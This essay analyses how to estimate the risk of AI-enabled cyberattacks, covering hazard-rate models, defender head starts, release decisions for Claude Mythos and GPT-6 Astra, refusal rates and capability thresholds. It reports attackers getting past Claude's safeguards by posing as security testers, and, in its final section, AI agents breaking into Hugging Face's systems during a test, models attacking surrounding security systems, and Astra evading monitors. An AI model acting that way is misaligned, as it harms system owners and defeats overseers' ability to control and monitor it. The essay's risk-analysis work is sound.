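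A capability can also make attacks cheaper relative to defence and still lower the risk. Halstead and Righetti imagine AI that helps leading states find more elite exploits. If those states have almost no interest in releasing worms, the extra exploits add little danger. Defenders, meanwhile, use the same AI to fix flaws that others might have exploited, so the added risk would be negative.

### Safeguards and a head start for defenders

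Halstead and Righetti asked respondents to compare open-weight release without safeguards with two other policies. In the first, developers keep their models on their own servers, fix known jailbreaks and train the models to refuse requests for exploits. In the second, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of security testers get an unrestricted version four months before it becomes open-weight. During those months, the public has a version with safeguards.

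The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought each policy would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm compared with immediate open-weight release. But respondents disagreed widely about the size of the reduction, and some expected it to be small.

Respondents mostly thought refusals would stop hobbyists and individual professionals, but more capable groups would get around them. Many worried that a capable group could steal a model, remove its restrictions and sell exploits to others, which would undo much of the benefit of refusals. Monitoring can reveal suspicious use, but a security researcher searching for flaws may look much like a criminal. Defenders also lose a useful tool when models refuse their requests.

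The policy also assumes that no open-weight model is better than the best of August 2024, a condition no single developer can meet. If an equally capable open-weight model were available, attackers could use it instead, so the survey does not show how much one company would reduce the risk by adding safeguards on its own.

Many respondents doubted that a four-month head start would be long enough. Defenders have a lot of software to check, and they may find more flaws than they can fix in that time. Some argued that the later open-weight release would cancel out the benefit, since attackers could keep using the model indefinitely.

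The formula shows when these objections are strong. Suppose a model is ready today, and releasing it creates a hazard rate of 5% a year, which falls as defenders use it to improve security. The head start prevents all misuse for four months and lets defenders begin at once. This table shows the chance of harm within four years of today:

| Time defenders need to halve the hazard rate | Immediate release | Four-month head start | Reduction in risk |
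|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8% | 0.7% | 60% |
| 1 year | 6.5% | 5.1% | 21% |
| 3 years | 12.2% | 10.8% | 12% |

If defences improve quickly, most of the danger comes soon after release, and a four-month head start removes more than half of it. If they improve slowly, the head start does little except shorten the time attackers have. The later open-weight release does not cancel the benefit in either case. These figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumptions that nobody steals the model or gets past its safeguards, and that seven organisations can protect the whole internet as well as everyone working together could.

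Existing data on patches don't show which row is closest. Users may install a patch within weeks, but organisations can keep old equipment for years. Defenders must also find the flaws before anyone can patch them. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos, without committing to release it openly after four months.

### How far ahead a developer should count

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires more safeguards. To set one, the developer must decide how many months or years of possible harm to count. In an appendix, Halstead and Righetti argue for about 6 to 12 months. They treat this separately from the question of whether AI favours attackers or defenders.

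Their main reason is that other developers will soon catch up. They cite an estimate that open-weight models are about six months behind the best models. Once an equally capable open-weight model exists, attackers can remove its safeguards and use it instead, so one company's restrictions no longer prevent much harm. Harm that would happen anyway should not count against that company's decision, just as the baseline risk should not.

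Their other reason concerns regulation. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. Matching a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today might therefore take only 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ in a year, which is below the higher limit but still above the lower one. Halstead and Righetti also mention that computing is getting cheaper, which lets more developers train such models but doesn't change how many operations the models need.

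The argument depends on other developers releasing equally capable models whatever the first developer does. Suppose a company is considering an open-weight release that would create a hazard rate of 5% a year. The table compares releasing the model with withholding it:

| Invented case | Added risk, counted over one year | Added risk, counted over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer certainly releases an equal open-weight model after six months | 2.4 points | 2.1 points |
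| There is a 50% chance of such a release after six months, and otherwise nobody makes one | 3.6 points | 10.1 points |
| Another release is certain after six months, and defences halve the hazard rate each year from the first release | 1.5 points | 0.2 points |

In the first case, Halstead and Righetti are right. The company's release brings the danger forward by six months, so counting one year captures the whole effect. The four-year figure is slightly lower because some of the early attacks would have happened later anyway.

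In the second case, counting only one year misses almost two thirds of the added risk. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, so if no other model would have taken its place, the company is responsible for the danger as long as it lasts. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can add safeguards or end access after a year, so counting only a short period is easier to justify.

The six-month gap also depends partly on developers' choices. If several companies each reason that a rival will release the capability anyway, all of them may release it, and none will count the later harm. A company's release may also help its rivals catch up sooner, since they can study and adapt the model. Governments can influence all these companies at once, so they have reason to count harm over a longer period than any one company does.

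Slow defences do not always make a longer period necessary. In the third case, defenders make no progress until the first open-weight release, so withholding the model mainly delays the same dangerous period by six months. The release therefore looks much worse when risk is counted over one year than over four. If the company instead gave defenders the model during those six months, withholding it from the public would reduce the four-year risk by about 2.0 points.

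A one-year limit can also leave out benefits. Halstead and Righetti expect safer software to start replacing older versions 6 to 12 months after defenders get the tools, so a developer that stops counting at six months would count the increase in attacks but miss most of this improvement. If the developer's release makes the improvement happen sooner, leaving it out would make the release look more dangerous than it is.

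Six months may also be too short to include all the attacks. In the AI scenario, a hacker needs three months to develop the exploit. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry took between 3 and 25 months of one person's work, not counting the exploit. At that pace, someone working alone would need between 6 and 28 months in total, unless AI also made the rest of the work much faster.

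## Release decisions for Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

Developers deciding whether to release a model test whether it has a dangerous capability, and the result determines what they must do next. They rarely multiply probabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's testing process. The company's researchers work out how somebody could cause severe harm with an AI system, choose a capability threshold at which such misuse could occur, and tie it to a score on a set of tests. If a model scores below the threshold, they argue that misuse is implausible and that the model needs no safeguards. If it scores above, they have to show that safeguards would keep attackers from accessing the capability.

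The test treats the capability as either present or absent. If it is absent, the estimated risk is roughly zero, however many people want to do harm. If it is present, the capability factor is 1, and the developer can then lower the risk mainly by making misuse less likely. The developer doesn't have to study attackers whom the model couldn't help, but the test treats a model just below the threshold the same as one far below it.

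A red team tests the safeguards by trying to get past them. Real attackers may try harder than the red team, so Shah and colleagues suggest giving the team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. The results show how hard the capability is to reach. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research, so a developer can complete the procedure without estimating the chance of misuse.

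OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without step-by-step human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working exploits for them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

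### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose exploits made Halstead and Righetti doubt their forecasts. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser during internal testing. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

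Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, which reports test results and safety decisions, that it had decided against general release because of this large increase in capabilities. It instead gave access to a limited set of partners for defensive work. InfoQ describes the partners as a consortium of technology companies in an initiative called Project Glasswing.

It is hard to say how much risk Anthropic removed by limiting Mythos to the Glasswing arrangement, because the answer depends on what the arrangement is compared with. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, and had previously given it to an even smaller group. Far fewer people could misuse the model under the arrangement than after a public release, but more could than before.

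Anthropic's policy didn't require the restriction. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the company had no capability threshold for cybersecurity at the time. An earlier version of its policy had put off defining one, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. OpenAI did have a threshold. In April 2026 it judged GPT-5.5, a less capable model than Mythos, to be at the High level, and released it with added safeguards. Anthropic therefore limited access more tightly than OpenAI despite having no cyber threshold, though its model was also stronger. A written threshold is more useful for holding a developer to a decision it would rather not make.

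### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reached its decision in stages. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent (a system that takes actions by itself).

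OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that by 18 August, work involving Astra had to meet the company's strictest security standard because the model "may have" the capability. Many tasks were still on hold while engineers moved them to safer environments.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored perfectly on a public test of exploit development. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system, and it succeeded against both.

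These results are strong, but the definition refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's published examples cover only a few. The framework allows for this by basing the final decision on a judgement of all the evidence. Outsiders therefore can't determine from test scores alone whether a model meets the definition.

Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version could do defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits. At first, only a small group of testers could use the advanced cyber features.

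Under the framework, OpenAI must also halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. OpenAI paused some of the work and continued the rest under stricter controls. On 1 September, it judged the safeguards sufficient for release, although two weeks earlier it had described revising the framework as future work. It is debatable whether the new controls amount to the standards the framework requires, and OpenAI made that judgment itself.

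### Why "cannot rule out" counts as a yes

OpenAI acted on 7 August as if Astra had the capability, 25 days before concluding that it did, because the company regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A few failed attempts are also weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model that succeeds 20% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

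Waiting for certainty that a model is dangerous before strengthening its safeguards can cost more than strengthening them too soon. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, releasing it with ordinary safeguards would lead to $10 billion in expected damage, and stronger safeguards would prevent 90% of that. Delaying the release to build them costs $500 million but reduces expected damage by $1.8 billion (20% × 90% × $10 billion).

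Expected damage prevented = 0.2 × 0.9 × $10 billion = $1.8 billion

The delay is worthwhile here, and would be at any probability above about 5.6%, so the developer doesn't have to decide whether the true figure is 20% or 60%.

An outside assessor does have to choose a value for the capability factor. If she reads "cannot rule out" and enters 1, she treats a rule for action as an estimate, and in this example she would overstate the risk fivefold. On 7 August, she should have used her own probability that Astra had the capability. After 1 September, she could reasonably have used a figure close to 1 if she trusted OpenAI's tests.

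At the Critical level, developers have another reason to act early, because even before release somebody could steal the model or it could cause damage during training. A developer that waits for proof runs those risks in the meantime.

Precaution has drawbacks too. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored, and it expected Astra's safeguards to obstruct some legitimate security work. A developer can also apply the rule so widely that it no longer distinguishes between models. Before Astra, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach the High level. That is sensible preparation, but it means outsiders learn little about a model from hearing that it was "treated as High".

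### The misuse factor depends on the release

Once a model has the capability, the chance of misuse depends heavily on who can use it and under what restrictions, and the developer chooses both. Researchers can study criminals and terrorists as closely as they like, but they cannot give one misuse probability for Astra. The factor has to name the release policy:

P(misuse, given the capability and a stated release policy)

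Each change in access requires a new estimate. The framework partly reflects this, since OpenAI requires a new assessment if it significantly changes how it offers an existing model, for example by letting users retrain it or by releasing its parameters. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes a safety review before each stage of development and release. In this review, OpenAI judges its protections against both the model's capabilities and its access. The paper also gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model OpenAI has held back to meet its safety standards.

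Access to these models tends to widen. OpenAI planned to extend Astra's advanced features from the first testers to the Blue tier of Daybreak, its programme for approved security specialists. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* explains that this tier offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI then released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, which it also rates Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model went first to selected customers in the Red tier, which covers authorised exploit development, and that OpenAI planned to include all approved Red customers within weeks.

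How a model is released could greatly change the misuse factor. In an invented example, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year if only selected partners have the model, 0.5% if all approved defenders have it, 1% if the public has a version with safeguards, and 5% if the model is open-weight.

| Who can use the capability (invented case) | Chance of misuse within a year |
|---|---|
| Selected partners all year | 0.1% |
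| Selected partners for two months, then all approved defenders | 0.43% |
| The same, but with a public version from the seventh month | 0.68% |
| Everyone, through an open-weight release at the start | 4.9% |
| Selected partners, until a rival releases an equal open-weight model after seven months | 2.1% |
| Selected partners, until a rival releases an equal open-weight model after four months | 3.3% |

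If the developer widened access as in the second and third rows, an assessor who kept the launch estimate of 0.1% would underestimate the risk by a factor of four to seven. The last two rows count misuse of the capability in any company's model, so the first developer's restrictions prevent only part of that risk.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best models. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put two leading open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If the same lags applied from April 2026, an open-weight model would match Mythos between August and November. Neither estimate was a forecast about Mythos, and a model can match another's average score while lacking one particular ability. But they suggest that a developer's control over the chance of misuse can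 last less than a year. A head start for defenders was valuable in the worm model for the same reason.

A rival's release can also change the first developer's policy. Under its framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

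#### What refusals show

Release decisions also depend on safeguards, but a refusal rate in testing doesn't give the probability of misuse, because attackers can try more than once. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 times would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. The true figure depends as much on monitoring as on refusals, and it could be much lower, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI may close an account after repeated attempts.

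*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, criticizes the framework for leaving it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. But the post treats misuse of models that stay on the developer's servers as a fairly minor concern, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before anything large happens, and the developer can then withdraw the model. This is plausible for fraud or ordinary hacking, where attackers repeat the same crime many times. It is less reassuring for a worm that could spread around the world in hours, because the first serious misuse might also be the worst.

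### Tying thresholds to estimated risk

Anterola and colleagues argue that developers should derive their misuse thresholds from expected harm. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to the additional harm that a model would cause, while OpenAI's thresholds refer to what the model can do, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Estimating harm would put them on a common scale. It would also bring release policy into the calculation. For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts per year, the chance of success and the harm per success. They subtract the harm expected without AI, add up the results, and then multiply by a number that represents access:

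Added harm under a release policy = exposure × added harm under public access

Exposure is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers. It is lower if the developer limits access, and it can exceed 1 for an open-weight model, whose safeguards users can remove.

For a model as capable as Mythos, they estimate that public access would add about $68 billion in cybercrime damage a year. Keeping this below $1 billion, a figure they take from Californian law, would require reducing exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. An auditor can use such a target to decide what to check, such as how often a developer's identity checks approve an impostor.

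However, a single exposure number can hide a change in the mix of attackers. About $50 billion of the estimate comes from common crimes such as phishing, and about $18 billion comes from more capable attackers. Suppose vetting customers prevents 99% of the harm from common crimes but only 90% of the harm from capable attackers, because they can steal an approved account. The added harm would then be $2.3 billion, more than twice the limit, and capable attackers would cause nearly four fifths of it.

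The dollar figures are also weak. They depend on an estimate of global cybercrime losses that could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Anterola and colleagues chose the exposure values themselves, and they assume that AI gives defenders no benefit. Their figure is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes, while the legal figure of $1 billion refers to damage from one incident. They make a strong claim only about public access, where the result stays above $1 billion across the whole range of cybercrime estimates. They found too little evidence to set any number for biological weapons.

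That uncertainty is the main argument for relying on capability tests alone. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes thresholds as tripwires. A developer commits in advance to act if a test shows a certain ability, so nobody has to predict when the ability will arrive or how likely each outcome is. People whose risk estimates differ by a factor of 100 can still agree on whether a model completed a task.

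Anterola and colleagues accept much of this. Their lowest proposed threshold doesn't depend on the harm estimate. A model crosses it if the model can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. Mythos completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Under this rule, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to add safeguards in April 2026.

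Anterola and colleagues say that a model should count as crossing the threshold only when the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate is above zero, so that one lucky attempt doesn't decide the result. But with the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once, so one success in ten attempts would be enough. A developer could also make a success less likely by running fewer attempts, which is why it is essential to fix the number in advance, as they insist.

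Mengesha and colleagues note that people can still dispute where a test's threshold should be or whether a model has crossed it, and that outsiders have no reliable way to check. A capability test also can't show how strong the safeguards need to be. But it is easier to check than a forecast, so it makes sense to use one to decide when a developer must act. It then makes sense to use a risk estimate to compare the developer's possible release policies, because an estimate can be off by a factor of ten and still correctly show that one policy is safer than another.

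### One observed espionage campaign

Records of misuse would be a better basis for the misuse factor than invented hazard rates. In the best-known case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers got Claude to cooperate by pretending to do legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of key decisions.

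The case shows that at least one capable group was willing to use a commercial model this way and could get past its safeguards. It gives little idea of how often this happens. Even if Anthropic had caught every such campaign, one case in a year would be consistent with a true average between 0.03 and 5.6 a year. Anthropic could see only its own service, and it would have missed groups that hid their purpose better.

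It is also unclear how much harm AI added. State-backed groups spied on companies long before they had chatbots, and this group might have attacked some of the same targets with its own staff. The group spied on its targets rather than destroying data on a mass scale, so the campaign is also no basis for estimating the misuse factor for a destructive worm.

A rising count would also be hard to interpret. CNA reports that OpenAI was seeing more attempts at misuse by November 2026. More people may have become willing to attack, but OpenAI may also have had more users or better monitoring.

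### Harm with no misuser

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents accessed outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In July, for example, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three-factor product excludes such incidents because its second factor requires a person who intends harm.

OpenAI treats a malicious user and a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) as separate routes to severe harm, each with its own safeguards. An estimate of total AI risk has to include both. If they are independent:

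P(harm) = 1 − [1 − P(harm through misuse)] × [1 − P(harm with no misuser)]

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing harm through misuse and a 0.3% chance of causing harm without anyone misusing it, or about 1.3% in total. If vetting customers cuts the misuse figure to 0.1%, the total falls only to about 0.4%, three quarters of which does not involve misuse. Restricting the release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing.

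After that incident, OpenAI built a test in which a model facing very hard tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. With its normal safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs in one version of the test, and Astra never did. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and could sometimes evade monitors when researchers told it to. Those monitors are one of the safeguards against harm that a model causes without anyone misusing it, so Astra may be harder to supervise although it behaved better in the test. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced that four outside organisations would begin evaluating the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.
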